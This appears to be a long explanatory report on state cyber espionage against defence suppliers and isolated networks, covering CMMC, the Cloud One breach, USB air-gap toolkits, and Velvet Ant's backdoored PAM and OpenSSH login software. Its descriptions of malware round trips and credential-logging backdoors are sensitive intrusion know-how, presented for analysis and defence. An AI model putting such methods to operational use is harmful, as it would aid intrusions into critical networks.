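Kidwell, a historian for the Air Force's investigative service, writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that much of the stolen C-17 information was not classified, sensitive or export-controlled, but that taken together it let China reverse-engineer many aircraft components. The claim is plausible, and she may know this from the investigation, but she names no component and cites no evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

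The resemblance between Chinese and American aircraft is weak evidence that China used stolen designs, though people often cite it. China's Y-20 transport looks like the C-17, and its J-31 stealth fighter looks like the F-35. But large military transports tend to have high wings and a tall tail because they have to load vehicles and use rough runways, and stealth fighters share shapes that reflect radar away from its source. The dates also limit what the Su Bin thefts can explain. The J-31 first flew in October 2012, five months after Su emailed the F-35 test plan, and its shape must have been settled well before that flight. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013, three years after Su highlighted the C-17 files, but China had started the programme in the previous decade. The stolen files could have helped its engineers with particular parts or tests, and earlier thefts by other groups might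 have influenced the designs more.

Having the drawings for a part also doesn't mean a country can make it. The Y-20 entered service in 2016 with Russian-designed engines because China did not yet have a suitable engine of its own. An engineer may learn from a stolen document which approach worked and avoid trying those that failed, but he still needs the alloys, machine tools and experienced workers to make the part.

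Prosecutors put a figure on part of the loss because the court needed one to calculate a sentence. The Air Force colonel in charge of the C-17 programme estimated the cost of producing seven of the stolen manuals at about $1.9 million, based on their 2016 page counts. For 2010 she no longer knew how many pages had illustrations, which cost more to produce, so she counted every page as text and got a minimum of about $1.5 million. The defence's expert put the cost at about $742,000, but he had not examined the manuals. These estimates cover only the cost of producing the manuals, and the files could easily have been worth far more or far less than that to China.

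This kind of data has uses besides copying, and they may matter more. A navy that knows which of its radars American submarines can recognise can change the signals. It can also prepare defences against a missile before the missile enters service. Neither use would produce a visible copy, such as a lookalike aircraft, so the 2018 theft could have been the more damaging of the two even if China never builds anything like Sea Dragon.

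### Security rules for suppliers

The Pentagon responded to thefts like these mainly by trying to secure suppliers' unclassified networks, and left most of the data where it was. The basic rules are in NIST SP 800-171, a document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, first published in 2015. The version that defence contracts use has 110 requirements for protecting CUI on systems outside the government. Among other things, a company must:

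- use multifactor authentication for network access
- keep logs that let it trace what each user did
- encrypt CUI when sending it over unprotected networks
- block network traffic unless a rule specifically allows it
- control the use of removable media

The requirements don't force a company to disconnect from the internet. It can put its CUI in an enclave and apply the rules mainly there, which is cheaper than securing every computer in the business. For many small suppliers, the remedy is therefore limited segmentation.

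Defence contractors had to implement the requirements by December 31, 2017. The Navy contractor lost its data within two months of that deadline. Nobody has said publicly whether it had complied. The Pentagon would not normally have known at that time, because companies accepted the obligation by signing a contract and the government generally did not check whether they had met it.

In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently implementing required security controls, including multifactor authentication. The Pentagon then began requiring companies to assess themselves and submit a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, down to a minimum of −203.

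MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's announcement of a $4.6 million settlement in 2025. Dishonesty is only part of the problem with self-certification, because a company will also leave out weaknesses it has failed to find.

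The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019, simplified in 2021 and began writing into contracts on November 10, 2025. It has three levels:

| Level | Information it covers | Requirements | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic contract information that isn't for public release | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | An independent assessor every three years, or the company itself for some contracts |
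| 3 | CUI for the most sensitive programmes | The 110 plus 24 more | The government, every three years |

In the first year, companies mostly had to assess themselves, much as before. Under the Pentagon's timetable, new contracts would generally start to require independent assessment at Level 2 on November 10, 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline. Level 3 is due to follow in November 2027, and the scheme should cover all relevant contracts from November 2028. A company that meets at least 80 percent of the Level 2 requirements can receive a conditional certificate and then has 180 days to meet the rest, although it can't postpone some of the most important ones.

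Small suppliers object to the cost. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend a little over $100,000 on each three-year Level 2 assessment. It left out the cost of the security measures themselves, arguing that companies had already agreed to take them. This is fair as a matter of contract law, but machine shops that had never really complied will still have to pay for the measures, and some may stop doing defence work.

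Independent checks should catch cases like MORSECORP's, and multifactor authentication and better logs would hinder hackers like Su's partners. But NIST's stronger measures against skilled and persistent attackers are in a separate document, SP 800-172, which CMMC draws on only at Level 3. The Pentagon expected about 1,500 companies to need that level, fewer than one in fifty of those that handle CUI. Most suppliers will have protection against ordinary criminals and careless mistakes, but the hackers in these cases worked for states. An attacker who wants a document that several companies share can also look for the company with the weakest security.

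### The Cloud One breach

CMMC covers contractors' own systems, so it would not have applied to Cloud One, the shared cloud computing platform that the Air Force launched in 2017. On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One. The Air Force uses the platform to coordinate operations and logistics worldwide, and it holds maintenance records, weapons tracking and personnel data.

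Stone and Satter (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that the breach could jeopardise a "vast swathe" of tactical, personnel and logistics data. The next day, the Associated Press quoted an anonymous person familiar with the incident, who called it a minor nuisance and said it had not affected any classified or "mission critical" systems. ABC News carried this account in *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026).

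Both could be accurate, because Reuters was describing what the platform holds and the Associated Press's source was describing what the hackers disrupted. Hackers can copy maintenance records without disrupting anything. "Minor nuisance" is an odd description, though, of a breach that has delayed software updates and the transfer of applications to the platform, according to the Reuters account summarised in ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026). US Cyber Command was reportedly still assessing the damage, and the White House's National Security Council was investigating, so it was early to be sure that the breach was minor.

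The Associated Press's source said the break-in happened in early 2026, while Reuters reported that staff had discovered it within the past month, during an upgrade. If both are right, the hackers may have had access for most of the year, unless they left soon after getting in.

One source told Reuters that the hackers had used a software vulnerability, but nobody has publicly identified it. The Air Force declined to comment on the affected systems. The Associated Press's source said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. That may mean the hackers no longer have access, but it doesn't establish how far into the systems they got.

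If the hackers did copy the maintenance records, the value would again come from combining them. One repair record shows that a particular aircraft needed a new pump, but thousands of them, read with the logistics data, could show how many aircraft at a base are fit to fly, which spare parts are running out and where the Air Force is sending more. An enemy would normally need spies or satellites to estimate this. No one has said publicly who the hackers were or whether any data left the platform.

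## Malware carried across air gaps on USB drives

The hackers in the cases so far stole from networks connected to the internet. Stealing from an isolated computer is harder, because somebody has to carry the malware in and the stolen files out. That person is usually an employee who doesn't know that either is on the USB drive.

### Agent.btz in 2008

In autumn 2008, a self-copying program, or worm, called Agent.btz spread through American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn later wrote, while deputy defense secretary, that it got in when somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In a speech reported by CHDS, a homeland security centre at the Naval Postgraduate School, he said that somebody had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think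 our classified networks could be penetrated". Copying data onto a classified network from a less classified one is routine, and the "no write down" rule allows it.

*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. The Pentagon banned USB drives and similar media from November 2008 to February 2010. Yet the worm was fairly crude. It was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk in 2007, and administrators could have contained it by switching off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a drive. The military also knew too little about its own networks. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers there were and still had no answer more than a month later.

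It is still disputed whether any secrets got out. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that it created a "digital beachhead" from which data could go to foreign servers. Officers who had worked on the clean-up were less sure. One told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but added, "who knows?" Another said it was unclear how much information the worm had taken, whether that information got out and who received it. Shachtman wrote that SIPRNet and JWICS, the Secret and Top Secret networks, had only very limited connections to the public internet, so a worm there would have had trouble contacting its makers.

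Limited network connections don't rule out a theft, because data could also have left on a drive. If a soldier used one drive in a classified computer and then in an unclassified one, the worm could have carried files between them. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. When Shachtman asked why a spy service would use such a weak worm, Lynn agreed that it wasn't "the most capable threat" but said that if something so basic could compromise the networks, the Pentagon needed a new strategy. His argument doesn't depend on who made the worm.

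### ESET's study of 17 toolkits

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks. After debating what should count, its researchers settled on malware, or a set of programs working together, that gives an attacker a hidden offline channel to an air-gapped computer. The channel could carry data both ways or only carry stolen data out.

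Seventeen toolkits from about 15 years met the definition, including four that emerged in the first half of 2020. ESET found that:

- all of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap
- all of them attacked Windows computers
- all of them were for spying, although at least one could also do sabotage
- more than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files, or files that Windows runs automatically from a drive, to get into the isolated network or spread inside it

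ESET was confident that every toolkit belonged to an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled, patient hacking group that usually works for a state. According to Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage*, one belonged to Sednit, also called Fancy Bear, the Russian group that phished American defence workers. Researchers have attributed Agent.btz to Turla, a group linked to Russia, but some experts doubt this. ESET knew of three other toolkits only from Vault 7, a set of leaked CIA documents.

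The finding about spying follows partly from ESET's definition, which excludes programs that enter an isolated network, break something and send nothing back. The study therefore can't show how common sabotage is. The Windows finding probably reflects what most offices use. The finding that every toolkit used USB drives is more informative, because the definition would also have included toolkits that used discs, sound or radio.

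### The round trip

Most of the toolkits work in roughly the same way. The attacker first infects an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, often by email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware hides a copy of itself on the drive. An employee then plugs the drive into an isolated computer, where the malware runs, either through a flaw in Windows or because the employee opens a disguised file. It collects documents and hides them on the drive. When the employee plugs the drive back into the connected computer, the malware there sends the documents to the attacker.

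ESET calls these toolkits "connected". A few others, which it calls "offline", involve no internet-connected computer and seem to need an accomplice on site to prepare the drive, run the malware and bring out the stolen files.

Malware built for sabotage doesn't have to carry data back across the air gap, as malware built for stealing secrets does. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010, only had to reach the plant's control equipment, because its makers had built the instructions for the damage into its code.

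Write-once discs and low-to-high data diodes can let malware in, but they carry nothing back out. Either would have blocked the return trip that all 17 toolkits relied on, as long as staff didn't also carry USB drives out. A worm like Stuxnet could still get in through either one.

### GoldenJackal

A hacking group called GoldenJackal has built two toolkits for air-gapped computers, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). The group used one against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and repeatedly used the other against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET did not name either victim or describe what they kept on their isolated computers.

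The embassy toolkit needed the drive to go back and forth more than once. ESET reconstructed the steps as follows:

| Where the employee plugs in the drive | What the malware does |
| --- | --- |
| Connected computer | Copies itself onto the drive |
| Isolated computer | Starts when the employee opens what looks like a folder, then saves details of the computer to the drive |
| Connected computer | Sends those details to GoldenJackal's server and receives more programs |
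| Isolated computer | Runs the new programs without anyone opening anything, and copies files onto the drive |
| Connected computer | Takes the files off the drive and sends them to GoldenJackal |

ESET inferred two parts of this account, because it never found the program that first infects the drive or the one that copies files from the isolated computer. It assumed that the first resembled a worm the group used elsewhere, which disguises itself as a folder. It inferred the second from a program it did find on the connected computer, which collected files from USB drives. The reconstruction is convincing, since that program would have little purpose if nothing put files on the drives. But it doesn't establish that any particular document left the embassy's isolated computers.

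The European toolkit was more modular and split the work among computers. Some collected and processed files, some passed instructions and programs to other machines, and some sent the results out. Defenders who found one infected computer would therefore have seen only part of the operation.

ESET thought it unusual for a group to build two such toolkits in five years. The second toolkit is weak evidence that the embassy operation worked, because a group would be less likely to build another if the first had stolen nothing. But the group may have replaced the first toolkit because it worked badly.

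It is unclear who GoldenJackal works for. One of its programs contains a term typical of Turla and another group, so the developers may speak Russian. ESET considered this weak evidence and did not attribute the attacks to any state. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* cites earlier reports of victims in Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and Turkey.

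### Infected drives in Japan's army, 2024 to 2025

Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network, and staff bring in outside data on USB drives and similar media, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026). The newspaper Nikkei reported in June 2026, based on leaked internal documents, that the army had used infected drives on sensitive systems for almost a year.

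*USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarises Nikkei's findings. The drives arrived in March 2024, while the army was helping after an earthquake in central Japan, and they bypassed normal purchasing. In February 2025, staff at a regional headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, noticed that a computer was running slowly. Investigators tested eight drives and found the same malware on six. Staff had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data, including troop movements.

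The army published its own findings on September 15, 2026. According to *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), a report on a Japanese security news site, a member of the headquarters had brought the drive in, although army rules prohibit using drives that individuals bring from outside. The headquarters then registered it as official equipment during the earthquake response, and staff used it from April 2024. They were supposed to scan it for viruses at every use but didn't. Investigators couldn't determine where the drive originally came from.

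CyberInsider also reported that security software on the computers had skipped the drives for reasons investigators couldn't work out. The army's rule against outside drives, its rule that staff must scan them, and the software that should have scanned them anyway had all failed.

The Defence Ministry says the malware was an old type that only copied itself and did not steal information or contact anyone outside. It found no sign that data had leaked or that the malware had spread further. Nikkei reported that the malware matched a strain that an American security company had linked to a Chinese hacking group. Both accounts could be true, because a spy group can also release or reuse a simple worm. The ministry has not officially attributed the malware to China or named it, so outsiders can't check the ministry's description.

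The drives look more like contaminated merchandise than a plot against the Japanese army. Nikkei found counterfeit drives with the same malware on large shopping websites, priced 30 to 50 percent below the genuine brands, and traced them to seller accounts in China. Such drives had also infected factories and research facilities. An intelligence service that wanted to track troop movements would probably have chosen malware that could send the information back. If the ministry is right about what the worm did, the worm had no return channel and wouldn't qualify as a toolkit under ESET's definition. With a return channel, it could have been collecting files for about ten months.

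The government then planned a nationwide survey of USB use in local governments (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*). Mie, a prefecture in central Japan, counted 12,357 drives in its offices and found malware on 47 (三村, 2026, *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了*). Staff personally owned 3,789 of the drives, nearly a third.

The figures from Mie's offices, which are not air-gapped, suggest how often a drive from an ordinary office might be infected. If one drive in 263 is infected, an isolated network that accepted five different drives a week would receive about one infected drive a year. Most of these would carry old, harmless worms. A state attacker who has already infected a neighboring office can get infected drives into the network much more often.

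Hacking groups still use USB worms deliberately, too. GetUSB.info's *The Return of the USB Worm* (2026) describes one that Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in a spying campaign against a government organisation in Southeast Asia. Such worms also spread between ordinary office computers, so finding one doesn't by itself show that anyone has crossed an air gap.

### Leaking data by sound, heat and radio

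Researchers have shown many ways for an isolated computer to leak data without a USB drive. The best known are by Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a profile of Guri that describes several. Malware can vary the noise of a computer's fan, change the air temperature in patterns that a nearby computer's heat sensors can detect, or blink a hard drive's light at a camera on a drone outside the window. The team even got data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block radio signals.

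New ways to leak data across air gaps keep appearing. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, reported a demonstration in October 2026 in which malware leaked data by controlling the power to a computer's USB ports, for instance by changing how a connected phone charged.

In 2021 ESET found no publicly disclosed attack that had crossed an air gap by a method more exotic than a USB drive. Some had been alleged, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. ESET concluded that organisations should deal with USB drives before they spend money defending against other methods.

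That's sensible advice for most organisations, because these methods only carry data out of the isolated computer. The malware still has to get in first, and a USB drive is the obvious route. The attacker also needs a receiver, such as an infected phone or a drone, close enough to pick up the signal. An attacker who can arrange that may find it easier to get access to a drive.

But ESET's finding is weaker evidence about the most capable intelligence services than about hacking groups in general. Investigators can find a USB toolkit's files on drives and on a connected computer years later, but they would have less chance of discovering a signal sent through a fan, which leaves no trace once it stops. Governments evidently take the risk seriously for their most secret rooms, because the American TEMPEST standards exist to prevent leaks of this kind.

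### What the gap costs an attacker

An air gap slows theft. Suppose a clerk at the embassy in Belarus carried a USB drive to the isolated computer and back every Monday. On the first Monday, GoldenJackal's malware would get in and bring back only a description of the computer. The group could then choose programs to send, and the first documents might come back on the second Monday. If they were the wrong ones, the group would have to wait another week to try again. An attacker on a connected network could do all of this in an afternoon.

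The delay makes an air gap better at protecting next week's plans than a missile's blueprints, if the attacker is patient and people keep moving drives between the networks. The State Department email that Chinese hackers read around the time of the secretary's trip to Beijing in 2023 would have been worth much less a week later. A weapon design or a database of background checks would lose less of its value even after a year.

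Attackers also lose most of their control. About half of the toolkits in ESET's study could only send data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance what the malware should look for and couldn't correct a mistake. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern or running a program from the drive. An attacker who depends on a clerk carrying a drive between the networks once a week can't respond to defenders within minutes, as the Russian hackers in the State Department's network did in 2014. The attacker may not learn for weeks that the defenders have found the malware.

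The whole operation also depends on habits the attacker can't control. It ends if the clerk changes jobs, loses the drive or starts using a new one that never touches the infected computer. With an offline toolkit, the attacker needs an agent inside the building who is willing to risk arrest. (A cleared employee who copies files on purpose needs no malware at all, and some networks that their owners call isolated have a hidden connection that removes these obstacles.)

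These costs probably explain why ESET found only well-resourced groups using such toolkits. An air gap deters most criminals, but for a state that badly wants the information behind it, the gap mostly adds delay and expense.

Isolation also makes computers harder to patch. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in Windows shortcut files in the decade before ESET's study, but a fix doesn't reach an isolated computer until somebody carries it in. Attackers can therefore keep using an old flaw there for years after it has stopped being useful elsewhere. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the study, warned that air gaps don't stop attackers from exploiting "outdated systems or poor employee habits".

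In its press release on the study, ESET recommended removing or disabling USB ports on isolated computers. Where staff need some ports, it advised cleaning every drive before use and preventing programs from running directly from it. It also suggested keeping email off the connected computers to make it harder for attackers to start an attack. Disabling ports is the most reliable of these measures because it doesn't depend on staff remembering a rule, such as the one the Japanese army already had about scanning.

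### What the public record misses

The only publicly known toolkits are those that somebody detected or leaked. Security companies mostly discover new malware when their software reports suspicious files from customers' computers. Air-gapped computers send no such reports, which ESET called a "significant blind spot". Several toolkits were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

The evidence is thinnest on the isolated side of the gap, where it matters most for judging whether a theft succeeded. In the embassy case, ESET had no copy of the program that took files from the isolated computer. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reports that ESET also could not work out how the operators of Ramsay, one of the toolkits that emerged in 2020, got data back from isolated machines.

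The CIA toolkits suggest that the public count is too low. The leaked documents describe the three as operating between 2013 and 2016, but ESET still had no samples of them in 2021. Without the leak, its list would have had 14 entries instead of 17. Other countries' intelligence services presumably have tools that nobody has leaked. Those tools could cross air gaps by other means, even though all 17 known toolkits used USB drives.

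Governments rarely disclose breaches of classified systems, because doing so tells the attacker what the defenders know and embarrasses the people responsible. Japan's army found its infected drives in February 2025, and the public learned of them 16 months later only because somebody leaked documents. *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026), a column from The Register, described infected drives that American pilots had used to plan missions in Afghanistan. It appeared in October, more than five years after the last American forces left the country.

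The record can also make air gaps look weaker than they are. ESET counted toolkits, and a toolkit that could cross a gap may still have brought nothing back. Nobody publishes a list of isolated networks that attackers failed to enter, and neither side would have noticed many of those failures, such as when an infected drive stayed in a drawer. The 17 toolkits show that states can cross air gaps and think it worth the expense, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

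## Operation Highland: ten years inside a network described as isolated

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia published its investigation of Operation Highland, its name for a case in which hackers had access to an isolated network for almost ten years. Sygnia attributed the case to Velvet Ant, a hacking group it links to China. The hackers got in through a chain of connected computers, without needing anyone to carry in a USB drive, so the network can't have been strictly air-gapped, although several news reports described it that way.

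### The victim and the timeline

Sygnia has not named the victim. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes it as a provider of critical infrastructure, which usually means a service such as electricity, water or telecoms. The organisation kept its critical infrastructure network on a segment with no direct internet connection and ran its public web servers outside that segment. No report suggests that the network held classified information, so the case is evidence more about the design of separated networks than about how governments run them.

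The hackers had altered the victim's login software to log passwords and commands, and investigators used logs from an older version to trace the intrusion back to 2016, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*. These logs are good evidence that the hackers were inside by then, but weaker evidence that they were constantly active, because a spy with lasting access might leave it unused for months.

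Sygnia had come across Velvet Ant before. In a case Sygnia published in 2024, the group went unnoticed for three years while using load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, to control other machines. Later that year Sygnia reported that the group had hidden a backdoor on Cisco network switches. According to The Hacker News (2026), whenever defenders find one of Velvet Ant's hiding places, the group moves to equipment they watch less closely.

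MITRE ATT&CK's *Velvet Ant* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, lists the group as active since "at least 2021". Its editors last changed the entry in July 2026, after Sygnia's report. The 2021 date is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the traces from 2016, but linking those traces to Velvet Ant still depends on Sygnia's judgement.

### From a public web server to the isolated network

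The hackers started with the organisation's internet-facing servers. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* notes that Sygnia's report does not explain how they got in. On these servers, they installed remote-access tools that looked like ordinary system programs and restarted whenever a server rebooted.

The hackers then turned two servers into a relay. They sent specially written web requests to a public server, which passed them to a second server inside the organisation. The second server opened a remote login session on a machine in the isolated network and ran the hackers' commands there. Toulas (2026), in *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade*, quotes Sygnia as saying that the hackers never needed a direct connection to the critical infrastructure network.

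The relay worked because the second server could log in to machines on the isolated network. Organisations often allow a route like this so that administrators can maintain systems remotely, which may be why this one existed.

The separation forced Velvet Ant to take over more machines, and the group might have been detected on any of them. But it could send a command and get the result in the same session, so it avoided the delays that GoldenJackal faced at the embassy in Belarus.

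Mitchell reports that the route let the hackers obtain "sensitive data" but gives no details, so the harm is hard to judge. The same access might have let them disrupt the infrastructure, although nobody has reported that they tried.

### Why changing passwords did not remove them

Linux programs generally check passwords through a shared set of components called PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules). Administrators usually log in to remote machines with OpenSSH, a standard program. Velvet Ant replaced parts of both with altered copies that still worked normally for legitimate users.

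Some of the altered PAM modules accepted a secret password the hackers had chosen, and some also saved the real usernames and passwords people typed. The altered OpenSSH programs recorded every command in a session, but the hackers could switch off the recording for their own sessions. They also added their own digital keys to servers' lists of approved users, which let them in without a password.

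If an administrator hears about a break-in and changes her password, the altered software saves a copy of the new one for the hackers the next time she logs in. They can also get in without it, because their secret password and their keys still work. If she then searches for the intruders, they can read the commands she uses and see how close she is to finding them.

Sygnia found nine versions of the altered PAM module, each built in a separate environment, and took this as a sign of a well-resourced group. That seems right, though the attackers may have needed some of them because the victim's servers ran several Linux distributions and releases.

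To remove the hackers, defenders had to replace the login software before resetting passwords, and close all three ways back in. A faulty replacement could have locked administrators out of machines that ran critical infrastructure. Sygnia built a laboratory to test the replacements first, Mitchell reports. The isolation made removal harder, because most systems in the segment had no internet access and staff couldn't download clean copies of the software to them.

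Other hackers use similar methods. *Backdoor exploit against telecom systems* (2025), an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, describes an altered copy of the same PAM module that collected passwords at an Indonesian telecoms company from at least April 2024 to September 2025. It does not name the group responsible. Xavier Mertens, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told Muncaster that criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency have long used altered versions of OpenSSH. He also thought AI could help less skilled hackers make such changes.

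### Whether this was an air gap

Muncaster called the Highland network air-gapped, while Toulas put "air-gapped" in quotation marks. *中國駭客組織Velvet Ant滲透關鍵基礎設施，潛伏隔離網路環境近十年* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology outlet iThome, described the network as completely isolated from the internet. In the passages these and other reporters quote, Sygnia more carefully described a "segregated environment" that the hackers had no direct path into.

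The network was segmented but not fully isolated, since at least one outside server could log in to machines on it. Mitchell said that "most" systems in the segment had no internet access, so a few may have had it.

Highland is evidence about segmentation, because the hackers used a connection that an air gap would have removed. It gives no reason to think that real air gaps are easier to cross than the USB cases suggest. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether an air gap is worth the expense, since a failed air gap would have suggested that patient hackers can cross one from abroad and then work inside almost as freely as on any other network.

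This argument could make air gaps unbeatable by definition, because any network that hackers reach remotely would count as not having had one. That is a serious problem for a minister or company director who, unlike an engineer able to inspect the cables, has only an assurance that a network is isolated. Highland shows that such assurances can be wrong for years. Ministers and directors need to know how often they are wrong, but nobody has published a rate.

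Sygnia described a similar case in July 2025. Another group linked to China, which Sygnia called Fire Ant, got into parts of networks "considered to be within isolated environments". The group took over network equipment and the software that runs virtual machines, then moved between network segments through "legitimate, approved paths". According to SecurityWeek, the equipment included load balancers that the group used as bridges between networks. In both cases the hackers used connections that the owners had apparently not seen as a way in.

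### How isolated networks get connected

American intelligence staff had noticed the same confusion over words long before Highland. The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019) is a leaked page about threats to air-gapped networks from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, last edited in July 2012. Its contributors wrote that some colleagues used "air-gapped" for a network with no outside connections, and others for one that merely had no connection to the internet. They also wrote that there were "fewer and fewer" real air gaps, because guards were replacing carrying data across by hand.

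The page covers several ways in which a supposedly isolated network can end up with a connection:

| Source of the connection | What the page describes |
| --- | --- |
| A mistake with a cable | Viruses got onto classified military networks in 2003 and 2004, apparently through unauthorised internet connections |
| Forgotten modems | Auditors at the Department of Homeland Security found 20 unaccounted-for modems in 2004 by dialling phone numbers to see what answered |
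| Remote access | A hacker who takes over a home worker's computer can use its trusted, encrypted link to the office |
| Shared peripherals | A switch that lets one keyboard and screen serve several computers connects electrically to all of them, and somebody might reprogram it to copy what a user types on the classified one |
| Cross-domain devices | A badly configured guard might let hostile code through |
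| Planted devices | In a 2004 exercise, Air Force staff playing intruders entered a headquarters with fake credentials and installed a device that joined two separate networks |

Remote access is the closest match to Highland. A company might install a modem or an encrypted link so that a supplier can repair a machine at night, then forget about the connection when the contract ends. The company may still describe the machine as isolated because nobody uses it to browse the web.

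Accidents seem to have been much more common than attacks on the approved crossings. The contributors wrote that accidentally connecting a SIPRNet computer to the internet "happens often". The NSA's threat operations centre had extensive reports of staff bypassing cross-domain solutions, but no reports of anyone breaking into a network through one. Some of this difference may exist because carelessness is easier to detect than an attack, since a careless employee is less likely than a foreign intelligence service to hide the evidence.

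Hackers were interested in the approved crossings. In 2009 a group that American analysts called Byzantine Candor stole a file from a defence contractor. It contained weak, unencrypted passwords for what the analysts believed were guards between NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and SIPRNet. The analysts had no reports that the group had used the passwords successfully, but the theft shows how information kept outside a classified network can help somebody get into it.

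The page is an old wiki entry, which is less reliable than a formal intelligence assessment, although it cites reports from the NSA, the CIA and others. Its figures don't show how often such connections occur today. But the types of mistake have probably not changed much, because offices still have cables, contractors and shared equipment.

### How defenders check

The obvious way to test whether a computer is isolated is to try to open a website on it. Most of the machines in the Highland network would have failed to connect, and an auditor might have concluded that the network was secure. But the hackers came in through a server that could reach the network from outside.

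A better check lists every machine that can connect to the isolated network, then every machine that can connect to those. Suppose only two office servers can log in to the isolated network, 60 other computers can connect to those two servers, and four of the 60 also serve the public. A diagram would show no line between the internet and the isolated network, but a hacker who took over one of the four would be two steps away from it. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told Muncaster that defenders often think in terms of diagrams and intended controls, while attackers look for what they can reach.

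Firewall records won't show a forgotten modem or a planted device, so somebody also has to inspect the rooms, trace the cables, and scan for wireless signals. According to the wiki page, an unauthorised wireless access point may be the easiest way into an air-gapped network. It gives the example of an Israeli man who installed one in a bank branch in Haifa and used it from a nearby office to steal about $90,000. Organisations can also hire people to attempt a break-in, as the Air Force did in its exercise. These checks go out of date, because an engineer can open a new connection for a weekend's maintenance and forget to close it.

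Defenders also need to check the software that controls logins, because the altered programs set off no alarms. Sygnia advised monitoring it closely, and The Hacker News recommends comparing it with copies known to be clean.

Believing its network is isolated can lead an organisation to do less of this checking. Managers who think no outsider can reach a network have little reason to pay for people to watch it, and staff will tend to assume that anyone logged in is a colleague. Help Net Security quoted Sygnia's warning that in such networks "the assumption of isolation can create a false sense of security".

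Sygnia sells investigations and monitoring, so it has an interest in giving this advice. Its warning was general, and it is unclear how much complacency contributed to Highland. Velvet Ant's altered software would have been hard to notice even on a closely watched network, and the group had also lasted three years on load balancers exposed to the internet.

Atkinson recommended "disproportionate monitoring and validation" for isolated networks. The few servers allowed to connect to such a network are a sensible place to start, because outsiders have to go through them and there should be little legitimate traffic to conceal an attacker. In the Highland case, a web server repeatedly opening login sessions on critical infrastructure machines would have been reason to call the administrators.

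## Insiders who took files off classified networks

An insider is a person with authorised access who takes or exposes information. Velvet Ant had to take over a chain of servers to reach an isolated network, but an insider already has a login and a building badge. The four Americans below all held security clearances.

| Person | Access | How the files left | Amount | Time before discovery | Who got them |
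| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, using SIPRNet | Rewritable discs | About 250,000 diplomatic cables, plus military reports | About four months | WikiLeaks, then the public |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor, using the agency's own network and JWICS | Removable media | 1.5 million documents, by a disputed official count | Almost 11 months | Journalists, then the public; Russia's share is disputed |
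| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard IT worker, using JWICS | Typed-out text and photographs of printed pages | More than 40 images, plus text | About a year | An online chat group, then the public |
| Nghia Pho | NSA software developer | Paper and digital copies taken home | "Massive troves" | About five years | Russian intelligence, according to press reports |

In at least three of these cases, events outside the network alerted the government. Manning confided in a stranger who reported her, Snowden failed to return from leave, and Teixeira's pictures spread to public websites. The government has said little about how it came to suspect Pho.

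### Wider sharing after September 2001

The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share information that might have helped them detect the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress then passed several laws to make them share more, and agencies opened many of their databases to one another.

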